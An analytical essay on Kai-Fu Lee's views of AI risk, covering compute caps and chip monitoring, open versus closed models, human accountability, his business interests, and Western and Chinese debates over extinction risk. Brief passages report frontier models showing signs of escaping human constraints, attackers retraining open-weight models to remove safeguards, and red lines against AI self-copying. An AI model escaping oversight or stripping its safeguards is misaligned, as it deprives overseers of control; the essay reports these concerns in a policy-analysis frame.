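- The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. This would help catch smugglers, but a chip's location does not show what the chip is computing.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would cap training runs at 10^24 operations and put every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips under monitoring.
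- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for laboratories and countries to cooperate in "pacing" the frontier with more outside observers, as reported by Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Observers could see research as well as chips, but only in laboratories that let them in.

An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that. At that rate, sixteen chips would take about five years to reach the treaty's cap, while a thousand would take about a month. Inspectors could therefore miss many small clusters without much consequence, but they would have to find the ones with hundreds or thousands of chips. A thousand H100s with their servers and cooling draw more than a megawatt, which is noticeable but possible to hide.

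Some of Lee's remarks lent some support to the case for limiting chips. He told the Economic Club that the chip shortage was a worldwide problem, and that a hardworking team without the best chips could build "a pretty good" model but perhaps not "the absolute best", which is the kind a pause on frontier training is meant to stop.

His objection gets stronger over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. A fixed cap would gradually stop working unless governments lowered it or also restricted research. The draft treaty does restrict some research, and Lee's remark that curiosity "cannot be suppressed" applies most strongly there, because ideas can't be counted the way operations can.

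The politics have also changed since 2024. 董 reports that in September 2026 Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk joined Amodei in calling for slower development and regulatory review, while President Trump strongly opposed the growing calls for regulation. Lee was probably too quick to call detection impossible, but no government has yet agreed to the kind of inspection a pause would require.

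### Open models and concentrated power

Lee thinks closed models are potentially more dangerous than open ones. He told the Economic Club that a system with an IQ of 500 or 800 would be "so amazingly dangerous" if one or two companies controlled it. Professors, students and entrepreneurs also cannot learn to train a closed model or align it (make it behave as people intend), because they cannot examine how it works inside.

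Hyde raised the usual objection that open models could help the wrong people build biological weapons. Lee replied that a closed model leaves the defence to one or two companies, whereas with an open one "the great majority of good people" can help. He pointed to Linux, the open-source operating system, which is no less secure for being open.

The comparison with Linux is only partly convincing. Programmers can read Linux's source code and find faults, but an open-weight model consists of billions of numbers, which Lee had told the same audience form a "black box". Outsiders can still study and retrain the model, which is valuable for safety research, but attackers can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. If someone later discovers a dangerous ability, the developer cannot recall the copies.

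How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called current models the most powerful cyberweapons ever created, according to 董. But in computer security, defenders can use the same models to find and repair faults, so wide access might help them on balance. A new biological virus is harder to deal with because developing and distributing a vaccine takes months, even if a million well-meaning people have the same model.

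Lee's argument about concentrated power still holds despite this objection, because a company or government with sole control of a far superior AI could do enormous harm. But there are remedies other than openness. For example, governments could require closed laboratories to admit outside researchers without giving everyone the weights. Openness also works against the pause he says he would favour, since anyone with the weights and enough chips could keep developing the model while the original laboratory paused.

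### Watchdogs and accountable humans

Lee distrusts voluntary self-regulation, but he also does not want regulators to invent a new system for generative AI, because he doubts they understand it deeply enough. His model is Google's search business, where watchdogs outside both the company and the government checked the relevance of results.

That worked partly because anyone can run a search and check the results. Outsiders cannot test a model that an AI laboratory has not released, and 董 reports Bengio's view that scientists inside often notice risks months before the public sees a model. Watchdogs would therefore need access well before release. On international rules, Lee told Project Syndicate in 2020 that global cooperation was "paramount" but that it was naive to hope for a single set of ethical standards, since no institution had the power to enforce one.

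In 2026 he turned to accountability inside companies. 证券时报's *零一万物李开复：AI没有办法承担责任* (2026) ("AI has no way to bear responsibility") reports that he told an investment fair on 10 September that AI can help managers identify risks and sort evidence, but final judgement and responsibility must stay with people. In the Macau interview in December he called AI's inability to bear responsibility its "fatal flaw" and asked how anyone could punish it: "Unplug the machine or remove the software?" According to Ganglani, he told the conference that every consequential task should have a human who directs the AI workers and answers to management, the board and shareholders.

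This is a sensible rule for ordinary business. It stops a bank from blaming its software for a bad loan, and it gives somebody a reason to check the work, though that person may not be able to. Lee also told the conference that a company could add 10,000 AI workers. If one manager working 2,000 hours a year answered for all of them, each AI worker would get 12 minutes of attention a year. With 100 managers, each AI worker would get 20 hours.

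Lee told the Chinese business site Huxiu in June 2026 that firms no longer need middle managers who only pass information along, because AI can show the chief executive what is happening throughout the organisation. Removing these managers would further reduce checking, because some of them would also have noticed when something was wrong.

Accountability gives a manager a strong motive to stop a dangerous system but no new way to do it. When Lee asks about unplugging the machine, he assumes that somebody still can.

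### What he sells

Lee has had a financial stake in AI for as long as he has written about its risks. Sinovation had made about 40 AI investments by 2020 and managed $3 billion by 2023, the year he launched 01.AI to build language models.

01.AI has since changed its business. Lee told Huxiu that building foundation models, the large general models that other products run on, had become a war of resources that a few companies would win. He now compares 01.AI with Palantir, an American company that builds data and decision systems for governments and large businesses. 01.AI sells AI systems and advice to chief executives, and "sovereign AI" to countries that do not want to depend on foreign technology. Huxiu puts 01.AI's orders at about 500 million yuan in 2025 and its contracts for 2026 at 1.5 billion yuan, and reports that the company is preparing to go public in 2027. Lee also sits on Kazakhstan's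 AI development council and has brought in 01.AI staff to help build the country's AI.

Several of his positions suit these businesses. In 2024 he praised open models while 01.AI was releasing them in competition with OpenAI, though he told the Economic Club that the company still had to make money and might not keep everything open. He warned about reckless technology giants in a country that he advises on building its own AI. 01.AI's customers would also need to fill the role of the accountable human he describes.

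Lee's financial interests do not make his arguments wrong. The case against concentrated power would be just as good coming from a professor with no shares. His exit from foundation models gives some support to his worry about concentration, though it also suggests that small open developers may not be able to prevent it. His investments do not explain why he changed his mind about AGI, because he had them before and after. Launching 01.AI did give him a new reason to describe AI as close to human level, but the check of the six abilities does not depend on his word.

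His interests matter more where outsiders must rely on his account of his own companies. Project Syndicate's interviewer noted in 2020 that Lee had recently said only a few of Sinovation's AI investments would threaten jobs. This is hard to reconcile with Parsons's report a year later that most of them were selling replacements for people. The companies may have changed their pitch, or Lee may have counted differently, but either account is weaker evidence than the payroll data.

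## How do people who fear extinction answer him, in the West and in China?

Lee's 2017 argument was about priorities as well as timing. He compared worrying too much about superintelligence to picking up sesame seeds and losing the watermelon, a Chinese proverb about gaining something trivial while losing something big.

The comparison claims both that talk of extinction uses up limited attention and that the nearer harms matter more. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, unemployment might be the bigger problem even if articles about extinction take no attention away from it.

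### Does talk of extinction use up attention?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich, is the best test of the first claim. The researchers ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in content.

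Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how big their impact would be. The immediate harms included bias, misinformation and job losses, so they covered Lee's main concern.

As expected, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, ratings of immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points, though they should have fallen if Lee were right. People in every group also considered the immediate harms more likely than the existential ones.

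One result favored Lee's view. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, the ratings were 0.11 points higher, which could easily be due to chance. The reported P-value implies a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as 0.42 looks unlikely.

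This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people stop caring about bias or jobs, but weaker evidence about the effect of reading them for years. The rating scales also make it hard to detect the competition that Lee described, because a person can rate every danger nine out of ten, whereas parliaments have limited time for debate and foundations have limited money for grants.

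The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

The philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for distraction in institutions. They broke the usual complaint into four alleged effects of extinction talk:

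- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation;
- it helps companies steer public discussion towards the future;
- it leads politicians to write laws about future AI instead of present AI.

They found little support for any of these. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. On lawmaking, they noted that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar harms and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job displacement. They conceded that some distraction was possible.

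The California example is less reassuring than it looks, because the legislature spent months on the bill that Newsom vetoed, and Lee's argument is about how such time is used. Uuk also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he is not a neutral judge of whether such campaigns do harm.

Some grants went up while the extinction debate was at its height. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. That was nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. But one grant is weak evidence about the whole field, and the foundation may have planned it before the debate intensified. Nobody knows what these budgets and laws would have been if no one had mentioned extinction.

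The UK House of Lords shared Lee's concern that policymakers could be distracted. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the Lords called fears about human existence exaggerated and said they must not divert policymakers from more immediate issues, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The Lords also said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

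People who complain that superintelligence distracts from more pressing problems disagree about which problems deserve the attention. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype*, a review of Russell's *Human Compatible* in Physics Today, objected that too many people were writing about superintelligence instead of "algorithmic injustice". Lee was more concerned about mass unemployment. If attention is as scarce as these critics suppose, the warnings about unemployment in Lee's books also compete with warnings about biased algorithms.

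Warnings about extinction may not even win much attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and found that public concern rose more when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. They want the public to press for AI regulation, and they recommend starting with the harms that Lee put first.

### A small chance of a very large loss

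The usual reply to Lee's second claim is that a disaster's importance depends on its size as well as its probability. A 1 percent chance of killing all of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive today means about 82 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. People who also count the generations that would never be born get a far larger number.

*Big bang, low bar* argues that the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the probability at which it deserves serious attention. It applies this reasoning to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

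Lee forecasts that machines could do 40 percent of the world's jobs, or about 1.4 billion of 3.5 billion. As a rough comparison, if AI were certain to eliminate all of those jobs, and losing a job were one-hundredth as bad as dying, the job losses would be as bad as 14 million deaths. Extinction would then be the greater concern at any probability above about 0.17 percent. If losing a job were one-tenth as bad as dying, the threshold would be 1.7 percent.

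Many experts give higher figures than either. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median estimate for an outcome such as extinction was 5 percent. In *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* ("Miailhe: if AI has a 20 percent chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"), 张 (2026) interviewed Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, who used a figure of 20 percent and attributed it to AI pioneers including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Miailhe said that industries such as aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power accept only risks far below 1 percent, sometimes as low as 0.001 percent.

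That comparison shows the argument's main weakness. Engineers can estimate the risk of a plane crash from past flights and tests of components, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. The 5 and 20 percent figures are opinions, perhaps well-informed ones, and multiplying them by 8.2 billion does not make them more reliable.

Experts argued about extinction risk at the United Nations in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, said that people developing AI believed it would cause extinction before 2030. *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* ("UN experts rebut AI 'doomsday' talk"; 陈, 2026) reports that Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the UN's scientific panel on AI, said stoking fear didn't help much. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, asked people to separate what scientists know about the risks from what they can reasonably infer, since experts disagree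 about the inferences. A few days earlier, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said there was a 0 percent chance that the world would end in 2030.

Huang's zero has no firmer basis than Miailhe's 20 percent. If nobody can calculate the probability, nobody can show that it is negligible, and the thresholds above are low enough that Lee would need considerable confidence to dismiss the danger. But someone can invent a one-in-a-trillion story about almost anything, and a rule that required taking them all seriously would be useless. The case for worrying about AI therefore needs a plausible mechanism, such as the one Russell described, as well as a big number.

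Where to spend money depends on how much the spending would help, so even a reliable probability of extinction would not settle the question. Suppose a billion dollars of safety research lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million. It would save about 8,200 lives on average, at $122,000 each, while the best malaria charities save a life for roughly $5,000. If the same research lowered the chance by one in ten thousand, each life would cost about $1,200. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Lee did not make this argument, but a supporter of his could accept that extinction is the bigger danger and still prefer to spend the money on unemployment, given evidence that retraining works.

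Lee's distinction between urgent problems and extinction also fails for biological weapons. In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* published a study of 17 threats to health. According to 字母榜 (2026), in *《柳叶刀》警告* ("*The Lancet* warns"), the commission put only two of them in the category that could cause extinction before 2100: nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI to design pathogens or toxins. It judged both unlikely. Lee had already put misuse high on his list, and in 2024 he mentioned the next biological weapon.

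The Chinese headline also says that AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity, but the commission's numbers do not show this. They measure lost years of healthy life. The figure is about 10.4 billion for malicious AI, in the same range as obesity, and 9.35 billion for nuclear conflict. If everyone alive died, more than 300 billion such years would be lost, so these figures must reflect a low probability or a much smaller disaster.

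### Few Western replies name Lee

Hardly anyone in the West who fears extinction has answered Lee by name. Russell's reply on timing also applies to Lee's argument, but he was answering other people. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses the Zurich experiments to argue against the distraction claim in general. Western readers knew Lee mainly for his views on China and jobs, which may be why his critics focused on those.

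Rob Atkinson, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington, attacked Lee from the opposite side. He accused Lee of frightening people about work, much as Lee had accused others of frightening them about superintelligence. In his 2018 review of *AI Superpowers*, Atkinson said its economics chapters confirmed his belief that computer scientists should leave the subject to economists. He placed the book in a "Luddite" tradition that he thought was gaining ground in the West, while Chinese elites, rightly in his view, cheered AI on.

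*AI 2041* got a friendlier reception as a counter to pessimism about AI. Lifeboat Foundation's *AI’s Threats to Jobs and Human Happiness Are Very Real* (2022) presents the book as part of a movement by people who feared that talk of existential risk was "poisoning the public against the technology". This fear is different from the complaint that such talk distracts from near-term harms. As an AI investor, Lee had an obvious reason to share the fear, and his 2017 remark about neglected opportunities suggests that he did.

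Lee was not among the prominent signatories of either of the main public statements from those who fear extinction. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

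A missing signature is weak evidence, since he may not have been asked to sign. The 2023 sentence is compatible with what he conceded the following February, that existential threats were "legitimate problems", though he stopped short of calling them a "priority". The 2025 statement would be harder for him to sign, because it depends on the kind of enforcement he had called impractical.

### Chinese scientists who disagree with him

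Lee's doubts were common among Chinese researchers in 2017. The Chinese science journal article *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点*, which presented his *New York Times* essay, also quoted Deng Zhidong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University. Deng said AlphaGo's victory depended on data from tens of millions of games and was no sign that machines were about to surpass human intelligence. Wang Fei-Yue of the Chinese Academy of Sciences described AI as a new kind of tool. But several of the country's best-known AI experts have since warned of extinction.

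Zeng Yi (曾毅), who heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing, is among the most outspoken. At the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026, he said the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction "always exists". His reason, as Guancha (2026) reports in *“AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在”*, was that people have not yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses. He said nobody could ever build an AI that was mathematically certain to be safe, and concluded that people should never let AI make decisions for them.

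The conclusion is stricter than the premise supports. People fly even though nobody can prove that an airliner is perfectly safe. The relevant questions are how likely a failure is and whether anyone could recover from it, and Zeng's point is strongest where recovery would be impossible. Lee and Zeng both want people to make the final decisions. Lee's main reason is that a machine cannot be punished, while Zeng worries that people who hand over their decisions may not be able to take them back.

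Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤) has had a career much like Lee's. He took over from Lee as head of Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, later became president of Baidu, and then founded an AI research institute at Tsinghua. Zhang and Zeng both signed the 2023 statement on extinction and the 2025 call for a prohibition. Andrew Yao (姚期智), a Tsinghua professor who won the 2000 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, also signed the 2025 call. *The Economist* reported in August 2024 that Yao considered AI a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons.

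Zhang's example makes it hard to explain Lee's priorities by his nationality, his years at Microsoft or his time in business. Zhang and Yao also do not ask people to choose between present harms and extinction. In May 2024 they joined Bengio, Hinton and others in warning of crime, surveillance and automated warfare as well as extinction, in the *Science* paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. The group asked companies and governments to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Much of that money could go to problems on Lee's list.

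These scientists work closely with Western colleagues. In March 2024 Yao, Zhang and Zeng met Bengio, Russell and others in Beijing and agreed on "red lines", including that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Senator Bernie Sanders later brought Zeng and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, together with the American physicist Max Tegmark and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Introducing their discussion in *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, Sanders said that the people building AI admit they may not be able to control it.

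### The party journal and Huawei

Concern about loss of control has also reached the Communist Party's publications. In January 2026 People's Daily published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), a dialogue between one of its commentators and Zeng. In November *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance"), an essay signed Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Its discussion of dangers begins with several that Lee has warned about, including deepfakes of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons that could escalate a conflict by mistake.

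Qing Yuan then warns of something "more alarming": frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and AI might develop unexpected goals during an intelligence explosion, possibly even threatening human survival. This is almost the reverse of Lee's order in 2017. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage in a shorter article eleven days later, so the wording is unlikely to have been an accident. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

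The essay shows what the party is willing to print, which may differ from its policy. Qing Yuan calls for gradual international cooperation and uses the subject to criticise unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs. But the government has taken some practical steps. Miailhe told 张 that version 3.0 of China's AI safety governance framework, published in September 2026, explicitly covers loss of control. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier risks* (2026) reports that China is drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, but that it generally treats advanced AI as manageable and continues to deploy it quickly.

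On 17 September 2026, days after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu (徐直军), told reporters in Shanghai that American companies might perceive a type of risk that Chinese ones could not, because the Americans had far more computing power. He said Chinese developers might have to "speed up their pace" until they too could sense the dangers, and that they should balance development against risk.

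Some of this is reasonable. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, shares the premise. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) quotes her as saying that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster and closer to the frontier. It is also hard to study how a very capable model misbehaves without having one.

But Xu's conclusion does not follow. If American laboratories have already found a danger, Chinese developers could learn about it from them and prepare before building models that pose it. If the danger is loss of control, waiting to reach it before deciding what to do is a bad plan, because by then it may be too late to correct. Huawei would also gain customers from faster development, since it is China's main domestic supplier of AI computing equipment.

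Unlike Xu, Jensen Huang dismissed the American fears, and he gave China as his example. He told a conference in September that nobody in China talked about AI doom, according to IT之家 (2026) in *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”*. But Zeng had talked about it in Beijing two months earlier, and *Qiushi* did so two months later. The commentator Parekh (2026) made a narrower claim that holds up better in *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*. He compared fourteen prominent statements on AI's future and found that most of the American ones named loss of control and gave a date within ten years for very powerful AI, while the Chinese ones gave no dates.

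Lee is unusual in this group because he gives dates for both AGI and job losses. He and Xu both want Chinese companies to adopt AI quickly, but only Lee has said he would support an enforceable pause. That puts him closer to Zhang and Yao on that question than his priorities would suggest.
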